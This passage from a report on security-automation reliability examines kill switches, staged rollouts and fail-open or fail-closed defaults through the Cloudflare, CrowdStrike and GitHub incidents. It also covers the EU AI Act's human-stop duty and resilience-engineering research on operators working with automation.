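| Narrow exception | Named accounts, addresses or machines skip a rule | Minutes | Only those named |
| Kill switch | One rule, model or function stops | Seconds | Everywhere it runs |
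| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the current one | Minutes to hours | Everything that differs between the versions |
| Staged release | A change reaches a few machines before the rest | Adds minutes to days | A small share at first |
| Expiry date | A rule ends unless someone renews it | On a set date | One rule |
| Break-glass access | An operator can get in when normal approval fails | Minutes, with practice | Whatever the emergency account may reach |

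An exception for the gateway's address would be the smallest remedy, because the playbook would go on disabling accounts that log in from other blacklisted addresses. But the operator can make that exception only once she knows the cause. If she knows only that the playbook is disabling too many accounts, she can put it in record-only mode. The log will then show which accounts it would have disabled, and this may lead her to the gateway. A kill switch would stop both the playbook and its log. Rolling the blacklist back to yesterday's version would remove the gateway's address, along with any hostile addresses that colleagues had added today.

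None of these controls restores the 1,000 accounts. To do that, she needs a record of every action, the reason for it and the state of the account beforehand. If intruders really had stolen the passwords to three of the accounts, restoring all 1,000 at once would let them back in. If the record names the blacklist entry behind each action, she can restore the accounts that had no other alert against them and check the rest by hand.

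### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Seventeen days after the outage that began with a bad Bot Management file, Cloudflare broke part of its network again, this time with a kill switch. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the failure lasted about 25 minutes and hit customers who accounted for about 28% of its HTTP traffic, the requests and responses that make up the web. (Cloudflare also writes that both outages caused errors for nearly all its customers, which is hard to square with 28% and may really describe November.)

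Cloudflare engineers were responding to a critical vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The company's web application firewall holds the body of each request in memory while it looks for attacks. To protect as many React sites as possible, the engineers were gradually rolling out an increase in the amount it could hold, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They turned the tool off because nobody needed it at the time and it had no effect on customers.

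The tool worked through Cloudflare's ordinary rule system, in which each rule has a filter that selects requests and an action to apply to them. Typical actions are "block", "log" and "skip". Another action, "execute", runs a second set of rules, and the tool used it to try out test rules on traffic. To turn the tool off, the engineers applied a kill switch to its execute rule. They had used the kill switch in several earlier incidents and they followed the written procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to an execute rule before. The software then did the following with each request:

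1. It reached the execute rule and skipped it, as the kill switch required.
2. Because the test rules didn't run, they left no results.
3. When it gathered the results of all the rules, it looked for those of the execute rule.
4. It found nothing where it expected a record, hit an error and returned an error page instead of the website.

The bug had been in the code for many years. It affected customers who were on the old version of Cloudflare's proxy and used its managed firewall rules. The new version is written in Rust, a language that prevents this type of mistake, and it handled the same change without trouble. In November the new version had crashed while the old one kept running, so choosing one version over the other would not have protected customers from both outages.

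The kill switch used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds, with no gradual release. Cloudflare was already reviewing that system because of the November outage. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back at 09:12.

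Spreading the change and its reversal therefore took about two of the 25 minutes, and 21 minutes passed between the declaration and the reversal. Cloudflare says it identified the problem shortly after the change, but it doesn't explain the rest of the delay. If the alert at 08:50 had triggered an automatic reversal of the latest change, the outage might have lasted about four minutes.

### Turning something off is also a change

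The engineers released the larger memory limit gradually because they knew it could cause trouble. Turning off an unused test tool also changed how the software processed customers' requests, though it must have seemed harmless.

A kill switch relies on code that rarely runs and may run for the first time in an emergency. An organisation should therefore test the switch on every type of rule it can disable, and check what the rest of the system does afterwards. On 5 December the test rules did stop, so a test that checked only for that would have passed.

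The organisation should also apply a kill switch in stages where it can. If Cloudflare had applied this one to 1% of its servers first, and traffic was evenly spread, about 0.28% of all traffic would have failed instead of 28%. A graph of errors across the whole network might barely have changed, but more than a quarter of requests to the chosen servers would have failed. Comparing those servers with the others would have exposed the problem quickly.

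The obvious objection is that a kill switch has to be fast. If a faulty rule is breaking most of a company's traffic, every minute spent on a trial stage prolongs the damage. Let f be the share of traffic that the fault is breaking and t the length of the trial stage in minutes. Let q be the chance that the kill switch causes an outage of its own, g the share of traffic that this would break, and T how long it would last. Ignoring the small harm during the trial itself, staging is better when:

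f × t < q × g × T

On 5 December, the test tool was harming nobody, so a trial stage for the kill switch was worthwhile however small the risk. But if a fault is breaking 80% of traffic, waiting three minutes for a trial loses as much traffic as a total outage of 2.4 minutes. A failure like Cloudflare's, with 28% of traffic down for 25 minutes, loses as much as a total outage of seven minutes. The trial would then be worth the delay only if the kill switch had more than about a one-in-three chance of failing that badly.

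A company needs a fast way to deploy changes in emergencies and a staged rollout for all other changes. Cloudflare's engineers used the fast process for a routine change.

### When operators can't reach the switch

Cloudflare had used a much larger kill switch on 2 July 2019. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) describes how an engineer released a new firewall rule at 13:42 UTC in Cloudflare's record-only "simulate" mode. The rule blocked nothing, but every server still had to check passing traffic against the rule's search pattern.

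The pattern was badly written and made the software try an enormous number of matches. In Graham-Cumming's simplified version, checking the text "x=x" takes 23 steps, and checking "x=" followed by twenty x's takes 555. The full rule used up the processors that handled web traffic on Cloudflare's servers worldwide, and the company lost about 80% of its traffic. A few weeks earlier, engineers had mistakenly removed a safeguard against patterns like this. Cloudflare's tests checked whether rules blocked the right requests but didn't measure how much processing the rules needed.

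Some staff wondered whether this was a new kind of attack. By 14:00 they had ruled that out and traced the problem to the firewall, and at 14:02 somebody proposed a "global terminate", which disables one component everywhere. It took them another five minutes to do it. Staff normally logged in to the internal control panel through Cloudflare's own access product, which was down. To reach other internal systems they had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. They later found that some colleagues had lost access because a security feature disabled the credentials of anyone who didn't use the panel often.

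A feature that removes unused accounts is sensible for ordinary accounts, since intruders look for forgotten ones. But operators rarely use emergency credentials, so it will tend to remove those before they are needed. A company can exempt emergency credentials, test them on a schedule and raise an alarm whenever somebody uses one.

Cloudflare's engineers used a global terminate to switch off the whole firewall and stop one rule among thousands. Traffic was back to normal two minutes later. Their rollback plan would have taken too long because it required building the complete firewall software twice. They then tested a fix in a single city, after moving paying customers' traffic elsewhere, and turned the firewall back on at 14:52. Customers had been without it for 45 minutes, although Cloudflare's other protections kept working. During the outage, customers couldn't change their own settings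 because the dashboard ran through the failing network.

Afterwards, Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, with a fast route for active attacks, and to add an emergency way to take the dashboard off its own network. But many customers still couldn't log in to the dashboard during the November 2025 outage, because its login page relied on another Cloudflare product. Fixing one such dependency can leave others, so a company has to keep checking that operators can get in when its main service is down.

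### Updates that customers couldn't hold back

CrowdStrike's endpoint protection product, Falcon, installs a sensor on each computer. The sensor runs partly in the operating system's core, where it can observe and block almost anything, but a fault there can crash the computer.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company's sensor receives two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went first to CrowdStrike's staff and then to early adopters. Customers could then choose, for each part of their fleet, whether to install the latest version or one of the two before it. The second kind, "Rapid Response Content", is data that describes suspicious behaviour to look for. CrowdStrike sent it out quickly to keep up with attackers, and customers could not delay it by choosing an older sensor version.

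At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released content for gathering information about possible new attack techniques. The content required the sensor to examine a 21st input, but the sensor supplied only 20. When it tried to read the missing input from memory it shouldn't have accessed, Windows crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mistake went unnoticed because the earlier content and the tests had accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor had never needed to read it. The program that checked new content was also written for 21 inputs.

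CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty content after 78 minutes. That protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but didn't repair those that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online. Customers who had stayed on an older version of the sensor could still be affected, because the content crashed every version from February's 7.11 onwards. They could delay new sensor versions, but that setting didn't cover content updates. Anyone buying a security product should therefore ask which kinds of update its delay settings apply to.

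CrowdStrike now sends new content to a small test group, then to successively larger groups. It waits at each stage to see how the computers behave and rolls the content back if there are problems. Customers can also choose when and where to receive it. However, a computer without the latest content may miss the latest attack. One compromise would be to update most laptops immediately and important servers a few hours later.

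The outages of July 2019, July 2024 and December 2025 all involved material that wasn't supposed to block anything: a simulated rule, content for gathering information, and a set of test rules. Record-only mode prevents a detector from acting on a wrong verdict, but the detector's code can still use up the machine's resources or crash it. Record-only rules therefore need staged release too.

### Emergency rules that nobody removed

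Some controls become harmful over time. GitHub found that people were getting "too many requests" errors during ordinary browsing, sometimes after following a single link. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* traces the errors to rules that engineers had added during past abuse incidents and left in place.

The rules blocked every request that had both a suspicious technical fingerprint and signs specific to GitHub. Only 0.5–0.9% of the requests with a suspicious fingerprint also had those signs. In the hour before the clean-up, the rules wrongly blocked three or four requests per 100,000. That share was too small to stand out on a graph of total errors, and GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media. A person whose browser happened to match both criteria could have been blocked repeatedly.

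Finding the rules took some work because several layers of GitHub's infrastructure can each block a request, and each keeps its logs in a different format. Engineers started with the times that users had reported, followed the requests through the logs of two layers, and then searched the rules themselves. Automated defences should record which rule and which layer caused each block, so that operators can find the rule and switch it off.

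GitHub now intends to treat emergency rules as temporary unless somebody makes a documented decision to keep them. An expiry date would enforce this, but a rule might then lapse during an attack. Expiring rules could switch to record-only mode for a week before they are removed, so that their owners can see what they would still have blocked and decide whether to renew them.

Exceptions need expiry dates as well, including those that a SOC makes for engineers' accounts during an outage.

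### Failing open, closed or stale

A security check can break before any operator can intervene, and the software's design then determines what happens to the traffic. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's old proxy failed closed, turning away every affected visitor because it couldn't find the results of some test rules. Letting them through would have been far better, since all the real rules could still have protected the site.

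In principle, a check should fail open, letting traffic through, only when blocking everyone would do more harm than the attacks it would otherwise have stopped. The figures below are invented.

| Check that breaks | Cost per minute of blocking everyone | Expected harm per minute of letting everyone through | Better default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot scoring at an online shop | $1,000 | $100 | Open |
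| Login check for administrators | $100 | $10,000 | Closed |
| Malware scan of incoming email | $20 | $200 | Closed, with mail held until the scan works |

These costs change with the circumstances. If thousands of bots are trying stolen passwords at the shop, the harm from letting them through may rise to $5,000 a minute, and bot scoring should then fail closed. The right setting can also depend on where a check is used. A login check for medical records might reasonably fail closed in a billing office, but an emergency department needs a way to bypass it, with a log of who opened which records. Operators should know the default before an incident and be able to change it.

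A check can also keep working with its last good data, which Cloudflare calls failing stale. This suits information that changes slowly, such as the features a bot detector looks for. Failing stale is dangerous for a list of cancelled logins, because a check using yesterday's list would admit somebody whose account the company disabled this morning.

Whether the software fails open or closed, it has to report that the check has failed. If Cloudflare's bot detector had marked its scores as missing in November, instead of giving every visitor a zero, each customer could have chosen whether to let visitors in or block them.

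### Cloudflare's repair programme

When the December outage happened, Cloudflare had planned but not finished changes that it believed would have reduced the damage. It froze other changes to its network and made this work its first priority, under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small". Cloudflare announced on 1 May 2026 that the programme was complete (*Code Orange*, 2026).

The central piece is Snapstone, a system Cloudflare describes in the full announcement. It packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the effects and reverses it automatically if something goes wrong. It can handle data files like the one that failed in November and control settings like the one that failed in December. Cloudflare writes that "in most cases" configuration changes no longer reach the whole network instantly, so some evidently still do.

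Cloudflare's products that are critical to customers' traffic now fail stale where possible. For those that can't, Cloudflare has decided case by case whether they should fail open or closed. It has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and to release changes to the least critical group first. For one service, that group is customers who don't pay. The same service started more than 50 releases in one week, so staged release doesn't have to be slow.

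Break-glass (emergency) access at Cloudflare was once limited to a handful of people with few tools. The company has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people took part in a drill on 7 April 2026. It has also turned its engineering lessons into mandatory rules. AI reviewers check all code against them and flag apparent violations for extra review by a person.

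Cloudflare's claim that this work would have prevented both outages is believable, because the changes address their causes directly. It is harder to judge whether the work will prevent other kinds of failure. On 20 February 2026, while the programme was under way, another outage cut some customers' own internet addresses off from the network. Cloudflare (2026) explains that some changes to such addresses still required risky manual steps, which the programme was meant to remove. As of late October 2026, Cloudflare's blog listed no later outage that the company had caused. That is encouraging, but a few months without one don't establish much, since the company had gone six years without a global outage before July 2019.

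### The off switch as a target

Security teams have good reason to be wary of all these controls. An intruder who gains access to a kill switch can disable a defence everywhere within seconds. Even when an authorised operator uses the switch for a good reason, the systems that the defence protected are exposed until someone turns it back on.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that during Cloudflare's November outage, some customers got their websites working again by routing visitors around Cloudflare, which also removed its protection. Aaron Turner, a faculty member at the research firm IANS, estimated that several high-profile sites did this during a window of about eight hours. The outage lasted less than six hours, so some sites may have stayed unprotected after they could have switched back. Attackers could have noticed the change from public internet records. Turner also suspected that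 some companies had relied on Cloudflare's firewall instead of fixing weaknesses in their own code. He gave no count of successful break-ins, so his account is evidence of a risk but doesn't show how much damage followed.

The episode also supports building a proper off switch. These customers removed an entire layer of security because they had no smaller remedy that worked. If they could have turned off bot scoring alone, they could have kept the rest of the firewall. When an organisation refuses to build an off switch, people who need to restore service will improvise one under pressure.

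Several precautions make a switch harder to misuse:

- A separate control path has its own login and network connection, so that it works when the main system is down and a stolen everyday password can't open it. It is also another entrance to defend. Extending emergency access to more staff, as Cloudflare did, makes a quick response more likely but gives intruders more accounts to steal.
- Two-person approval means that an intruder has to control two accounts, and it gives an honest operator a chance to catch her own mistake. But the second person may be asleep. A company could let one person put a single rule in record-only mode for half an hour, and require two people to disable a whole product or extend the time.
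- Logging should send each use of the switch to a place where the user can't edit it, and notify the rest of the team at once. Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested asking after the November outage what people had turned off, for how long, who had approved it and whether there was a plan to reverse it. A log can require the first answers before the switch works.
- Narrow scope limits the switch to one rule, region or group of customers.
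- Automatic restoration turns the defence back on after a set time unless somebody extends the pause.

Narrow scope and automatic restoration are especially effective together. If a company turns off the firewall for all 1,000 of its websites for eight hours, it creates 8,000 site-hours of exposure. If it turns off the firewall for only the 20 sites with a problem, and the firewall automatically returns after 30 minutes, the exposure is 10 site-hours.

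Automatic restoration could also bring back the fault that led someone to switch the defence off. The defence should therefore return to a small share of traffic first, much as Cloudflare tested its repaired firewall in one city in 2019. Once it is fully back, the team should search the exposed systems for intruders who got in in the meantime, because restoring the defence won't remove them.

If a security check fails open, anyone who can break it can get past it. A sudden failure of a check should always raise an alert, and important systems shouldn't depend on a single check.

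### What law and standards ask

The European Union's AI Act contains an explicit duty to let people stop an AI system. Article 14 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

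- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

Leaving the system in a safe state matters as much as having a kill switch. On 5 December, Cloudflare's kill switch stopped the test rules but left the proxy unable to serve websites.

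The duty does not apply yet. The European Union postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing late technical standards and unfinished national arrangements that made compliance harder than expected. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for uses that the Act lists individually, including critical infrastructure. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. A listed system that is on the market before its start date is covered only if it is substantially modified later, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

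Most automated security tools will probably fall outside Article 14 even then. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it serves as a "safety component", but the Act's introductory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components "intended to be used solely for cybersecurity purposes". As an example of a system that is not high-risk, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page describes one that watches an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) make the same exclusion.

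The boundary is less clear for tools that act. The system in the Commission's example only raises alerts and operates independently of the equipment that controls the grid. A tool that could disconnect that equipment on its own might be harder to describe as purely cybersecurity. The 2026 amendment ties a safety function to the provider's intended purpose, which favours providers of security tools. But Orrick notes that a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety. The Commission's example doesn't establish which consideration would take priority.

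The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing voluntary guidance on using AI for defence, protecting AI systems and resisting attacks that use AI. For defence, the preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), recommends that people review AI's actions when analysing suspicious events and check its estimates of an incident's extent against reliable data. It also calls for AI findings to include context and confidence scores, and suggests reserving computing power so that AI defences can still run during an incident.

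NIST closed comments on the draft in January 2026 and held three working sessions on it in April and May. NIST has since changed "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" in the draft's name. In November 2026, the status on NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page was still "Reviewing Comments".

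## What resilience engineering says about design

Counting the rows in Cloudflare's feature file would have prevented one Cloudflare outage, and testing the company's kill switch on every type of rule would probably have prevented another. Both precautions are much easier to think of afterwards. Resilience engineering is the study of how people and technology keep a system working through events its designers did not foresee. Its researchers assume that any list of known faults is incomplete, and ask what helps operators cope with faults that aren't on it.

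### Where the field came from

Resilience engineering grew out of research on accidents in aviation, power stations and factories. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes how, after failures in these industries and in medicine, people repeatedly blame an unreliable individual for undermining a design that otherwise worked, and then tend to stop looking for causes. In the early 1980s, Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and other researchers began to study operators and machines as a single system. By the mid-2000s, they were calling this work resilience engineering.

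To prevent known faults, engineers list what can go wrong, build a barrier against each item, and train people to follow procedures. *The ironies of human factors (2025)* argues that these measures would rarely succeed without variation in how people work, and disputes the usual reason for the training and procedures, which is that such variation is a liability. For example, an analyst might close an alert because she overheard a colleague mention a new network scanner, which no playbook would tell her to do. Variation can also do harm, as when analysts write blanket suppression rules to get through a shift and those rules hide an attacker.

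An organisation needs both approaches, partly because it can't fix even known faults immediately. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about reliability, points out in *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) that repairs take time and carry their own risks. He expects many incidents to involve a known weakness that engineers are still fixing, as Cloudflare's did.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

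Resilience engineering's most famous text, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is older than the field's name. It is about industrial plants where computers had taken over control of a continuous process. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as many of their tasks as possible, and the operators keep the ones the designer couldn't work out how to automate. *A Mature Role for Automation* (2013), an essay for engineers who run websites, calls this the "left-over principle".

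The operators then have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder. Practised operators adjust a process smoothly, with few actions, while novices overshoot in one direction and then the other. After months of monitoring, practised operators may perform like novices. They may then be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. They also need more skill than usual, because they take over only when something is wrong.

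An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a sudden takeover leaves no time for this.

Monitoring is hard because people can't keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. And if a company uses a computer because it can weigh more information than a person, the person monitoring it has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", since they can't check in real time whether its decisions are right.

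Her paper suggests several requirements for automated detection:

- **Hand over with context.** When software passes a case to an analyst, it should include what has changed, what the software has already done, which steps failed and what remains unknown.
- **Fail obviously.** Automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer cope. A detector that has lost an input should report the loss instead of producing a normal-looking score.
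- **Match the response to the speed of the failure.** Like the cost rule for containment, Bainbridge's advice leaves cheap or very urgent responses to software. For slower failures, a well-rehearsed first step can buy operators time to think.
- **Pay for practice.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or giving them a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their operators get the least experience of trouble.

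Operators may want this practice too. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

### When automation surprises its operators

*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) discusses a problem that researchers had found among airline pilots. An automation surprise occurs when the autopilot does something the crew didn't expect, or fails to do something they did expect. It usually starts when the pilots are wrong about what the system is doing. Woods (2015) lists the questions that operators ask at such moments, including "What will it do next?" and "How do I stop it from doing that?"

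Suppose a SOC's containment software has a normal mode and an emergency mode that isolates machines on weaker evidence. The evening shift turns on emergency mode during a scare and forgets to turn it off. At 3 a.m., the software isolates a server over an alert that it would pass to a person in normal mode, and the night analyst concludes that the evidence must be strong.

Security detection software should show its current mode and who or what changed it. Aviation has had similar rules for decades. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a US design standard, requires an automated system to keep users informed of its mode and intent, report failures and degraded performance, and allow manual override.

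Researchers disagree about why automation surprises people. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts two accounts. One judges an individual's thinking against what she should have known. The other looks at how people make sense of events together with their colleagues and equipment. A manager who accepts the first account might retrain the night analyst to check the detection system's mode. Under the second, he would show the mode on every alert and add it to the shift handover, which would also help analysts who missed the training.

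### Predictable and directable machines

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) begins with what people need to work together. They have to agree to cooperate, be able to predict each other's actions and redirect each other when priorities change, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share.

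Klein and colleagues thought that no machine of their time or the foreseeable future could fully enter into such an agreement. Language models have since become much better at conversation, but the narrower requirements still apply. An agent should make its upcoming actions obvious, and operators should be able to change its limits while it runs. Klein and colleagues suggest setting these limits through explicit policies, so that nobody has to rewrite the agent's code. For example, an analyst could impose a one-hour ban on isolating database servers without changing the agent's other permissions.

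Adaptability can conflict with predictability. An AI agent may handle a new attack better than a fixed playbook, but it may also be harder to predict, because the playbook takes the same steps every time. A SOC can reduce the conflict by letting the agent investigate freely but limiting its containment actions to a short, fixed list.

Automation has to warn its operators before it reaches its limits. When ice builds up on an aircraft's wing, the autopilot can correct for the uneven lift, so the crew may notice nothing until the autopilot can no longer compensate. They then have to take over suddenly, when the aircraft is already hard to control. Containment software that may isolate 20 laptops an hour could cause a similar problem if it gave no warning until the twentieth. But Klein and colleagues caution that fixed warning thresholds usually trigger too early or too late. For example, 15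 isolations in 50 minutes may need no response, while five in one minute probably do.

Klein and colleagues also watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The commander phoned one of his staff because he couldn't tell whether the man had seen it. A SOC has the same problem when software posts an urgent alert in a busy chat channel, so such alerts should require a named person to acknowledge them. But every acknowledgement takes time, and Klein and colleagues count limiting such demands as a requirement in itself. It makes sense to reserve acknowledgements for messages that could change what somebody does next.

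### Stretching at the limit

*Human-Hardware-in-the-Loop simulations* (Simone, Bortolini and colleagues, 2025) summarises graceful extensibility, the subject of Woods's 2018 theory, as a system's ability to keep adapting as it approaches or passes its limits. A brittle system, by contrast, works well up to its limit and then collapses.

In practice, people usually do the stretching. O'Reilly's *Resilience in Software and Systems*, a chapter on applying these ideas to security, gives the example of a hospital emergency department facing more patients than it can safely treat. Staff work harder, change their priorities and call in colleagues. A SOC can do the same, but only if somebody notices the problem while there is still time to get help. A simple forecast can give that warning:

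time left = (queue limit − alerts waiting) ÷ (alerts arriving per hour − alerts handled per hour)

Suppose a night shift can triage 20 alerts an hour and doesn't want any alert to wait more than two hours, so its queue limit is 40. Ten alerts are waiting when a failure raises arrivals from 12 an hour to 80. The queue now grows by 60 alerts an hour and will reach its limit in 30 minutes. A fixed warning at 35 alerts would come after 25 minutes, leaving only five minutes to find help. A forecast based on the queue's growth rate would give a warning as soon as the new arrival rate is clear.

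Hollnagel describes resilience as the abilities to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. These lead to fairly ordinary requirements for automated detection. Responding takes rehearsed actions and people with time to carry them out. Monitoring has to cover the detectors and the analysts' workload as well as the network. Learning means reviewing nights that went well as well as those that went badly. Anticipating includes telling the SOC about planned changes and predicting which detectors will misfire.

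### A failover during a suspected intrusion

An invented incident shows how these requirements fit together. A company runs its payment service from two data centres, North and South. At 1:50 a.m., a detector raises an alert because an engineer's administrator account has logged in from an unfamiliar device. At 2:00, North loses power and South takes over all traffic. At 2:04, the same account starts copying the customer database in South. The containment software schedules the database server for isolation at 2:19, which would stop payments everywhere because North is already down.

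The company had anticipated part of this because its traffic detector had mistaken redirected customers for an attack during an earlier planned failover. The detector now switches to record-only mode when a failover begins, and the analyst's screen shows that it did so at 2:00. The detectors that monitor accounts stay on, because an intruder is harder to notice during a failover.

The analyst sees the scheduled isolation and the button to cancel it. She doesn't know whether the copying is a repair or a theft, so she takes the well-rehearsed step to gain time: she replaces the isolation with a one-hour block on connections from the server to addresses outside the company. A repair inside the company can continue, and an intruder can't easily send the data out.

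Meanwhile, the forecast shows that the alert queue will reach its limit in about half an hour. She calls in a colleague, who is online by 2:25. The software gives him a one-page handover that lists the two events, the cancelled isolation, the temporary block, the detector in record-only mode, the logs missing from North, and the unanswered question of who is using the account. He reads for several minutes before he changes anything.

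At 2:31, he reaches the engineer on a phone number from the staff directory. She is copying the database to prepare a repair, but she didn't log in at 1:50. There is both a power failure and an intruder. He ends the session on the unfamiliar device and leaves hers running while she changes her password. Disabling the whole account would have stopped the repair.

In a review the next day, the team finds that the first analyst could have phoned the engineer much sooner if she had known where to find the number. The team adds emergency phone numbers to alerts about administrator accounts. It also records that the scheduled isolation would have stopped all payments, and changes the list of protected assets so that it includes the surviving database server during any failover.

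None of this guarantees a good result. If the engineer had slept through her phone, the analysts would have had to choose between a possible theft and a longer outage, but they would still have known what the software was about to do and been able to change it.

### What incident reports show

The VOID, a public database of software incident reports, provides some of the few numbers on how automation behaves in real incidents. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automated", "load balancing", "retry storm" and "self-healing", and found 459. After an initial round of coding, 189 remained for analysis. The codes recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it, and whether people had to intervene.

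People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents, or about 142 if the figure covers all 189. Nash also found that automation often played several roles in the same incident and could unexpectedly make it worse. The VOID (2024) gives examples such as retry storms, in which software floods a struggling service with repeated requests, and automation that interfered with operators' access to logs. The problems left for people were usually more complicated than those the automation was built to handle, much as Bainbridge had predicted.

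The study is a useful catalogue of ways automation can hinder operators. The 75% figure is harder to interpret because the study has no comparison group. People may have to intervene at least as often in incidents without automation.

Hochstein describes a related pattern in which systems meant to improve reliability contribute to major failures. He likes kill switches and wants operators to have more such controls, but notes that every reliability feature adds complexity and can create new ways to fail. Cloudflare's kill switch fits this pattern, as do Azure's flood protection, the health check that restarted working servers in Sweden, and the traffic redistribution that spread Microsoft 365's failure. The VOID's podcast episode *Laura Nolan and Control Pain* discusses outages with similar factors at Slack, Google, Meta and Reddit.

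#### Does selection explain the pattern?

Selection could explain much of it. When automation fixes a problem by itself, customers notice nothing and the company rarely publishes a report. Suppose automation handles 10,000 faults, fixing 9,800 alone, and people intervene in the other 200. If the company publishes reports on 50 of the 9,800 and 150 of the 200, people will have intervened in 75% of the published incidents but only 2% of the faults. These figures are invented, but the VOID study does not rule out a gap of this size.

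Protective systems at reliable companies stop most ordinary faults, so a large share of the remaining outages will be those in which the protection failed or caused the trouble. Protective software that handles every request will also be involved in nearly every outage, even those it didn't cause.

People can also see patterns in chance events. Hochstein calculates that if 12 plane crashes a year occur at random, the probability of exactly one in each month is about 0.005%. Two Cloudflare outages within 17 days are therefore weak evidence that the company was becoming less reliable. In both outages, however, a change spread across the whole network without a staged release.

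Selection affects how common the pattern looks, but not what happened in each case. Cloudflare's websites were working until engineers used the kill switch and failed when they used it, so the switch caused that outage. Cases like this are a reason to test protective systems as carefully as any other system, whether or not the 75% figure is accurate.

A company would have to count the faults its protective automation fixes, as well as those it causes, to find out whether the automation does more harm than good. InfoQ reports that an earlier VOID study recommended investigating what goes right, and quotes Fred Hebert's view that near misses usually deserve more attention than incidents because nobody is looking for someone to blame after a near miss. A SOC could start by logging every automatic containment, including uneventful ones, and checking a random sample.

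### Rehearsing failures

Security chaos engineering means deliberately introducing faults or simulated attacks to test whether a system can cope with them. O'Reilly's chapter treats failure as normal in any complex system and presents these experiments as a way to find weaknesses before they affect customers. An experiment starts with a specific expectation, such as "we will notice within ten minutes if a directory server stops sending logs". The team then causes that fault on a small scale, with somebody ready to reverse it, and compares the result with the expectation.

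The table suggests rehearsals based on failures at Cloudflare and elsewhere.

| What the team does | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Stops the logs from one directory server | Minutes until somebody notices, and whether alerts show that data is missing |
| Gives a few test machines a faulty feature file | Whether the software rejects it, and how long operators suspect an attack |
| Plants signs of an intrusion during a planned failover | Share of planted alerts found, and number of harmless machines isolated |
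| Turns off the AI triage tool for a shift | Speed and accuracy without it, and which tasks nobody can do by hand |
| Blocks the usual login to the control panel | Minutes until somebody stops a playbook by the emergency route |

Turning off the tool also gives analysts the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended. But she warned against frequently staging computer failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. A SOC that plants false verdicts should therefore keep them rare and tell analysts afterwards which ones were tests.

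Rehearsals produce little data. Ten successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of about one in four. Rehearsals also cover only faults that somebody has thought of, since, as Bainbridge noted, nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommended teaching general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. In a SOC, these strategies might include checking the detector's inputs first and choosing containment that is easy to reverse.

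O'Reilly's chapter also distinguishes acute stresses, such as a ransomware attack or a monitoring outage, from chronic ones, such as staff turnover, burnout and poor-quality alerts. Chronic stresses reduce a team's ability to handle an acute one. A rehearsal held on a quiet day with the best analysts present may therefore overestimate how well the team would handle a real incident.

#### Experts and novices under attack

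Simone and colleagues ran one of the few experiments to measure operators' performance during a cyberattack. They used a small experimental plant that uses water and air to imitate oil and gas extraction. Operators could control it through an app or by hand. They were classed as experts if they had worked at the plant for more than a year, and as novices otherwise.

In one scenario, the attack made a sensor report too little water in a tank. The automatic controller closed the outlet valve, and the tank began to fill. In the other, a sensor reported too little pressure, so the controller kept air in and the real pressure rose. Operators had to notice the problem, disable the automatic control, shut the plant down, recalibrate the sensor and restart.

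| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect false water level | 262 s | 434 s |
| Time to restore the plant afterwards | 31 s | 31 s |
| Time to detect false pressure | 238 s | 289 s |
| Time to restore the plant afterwards | 1,591 s | 1,597 s |

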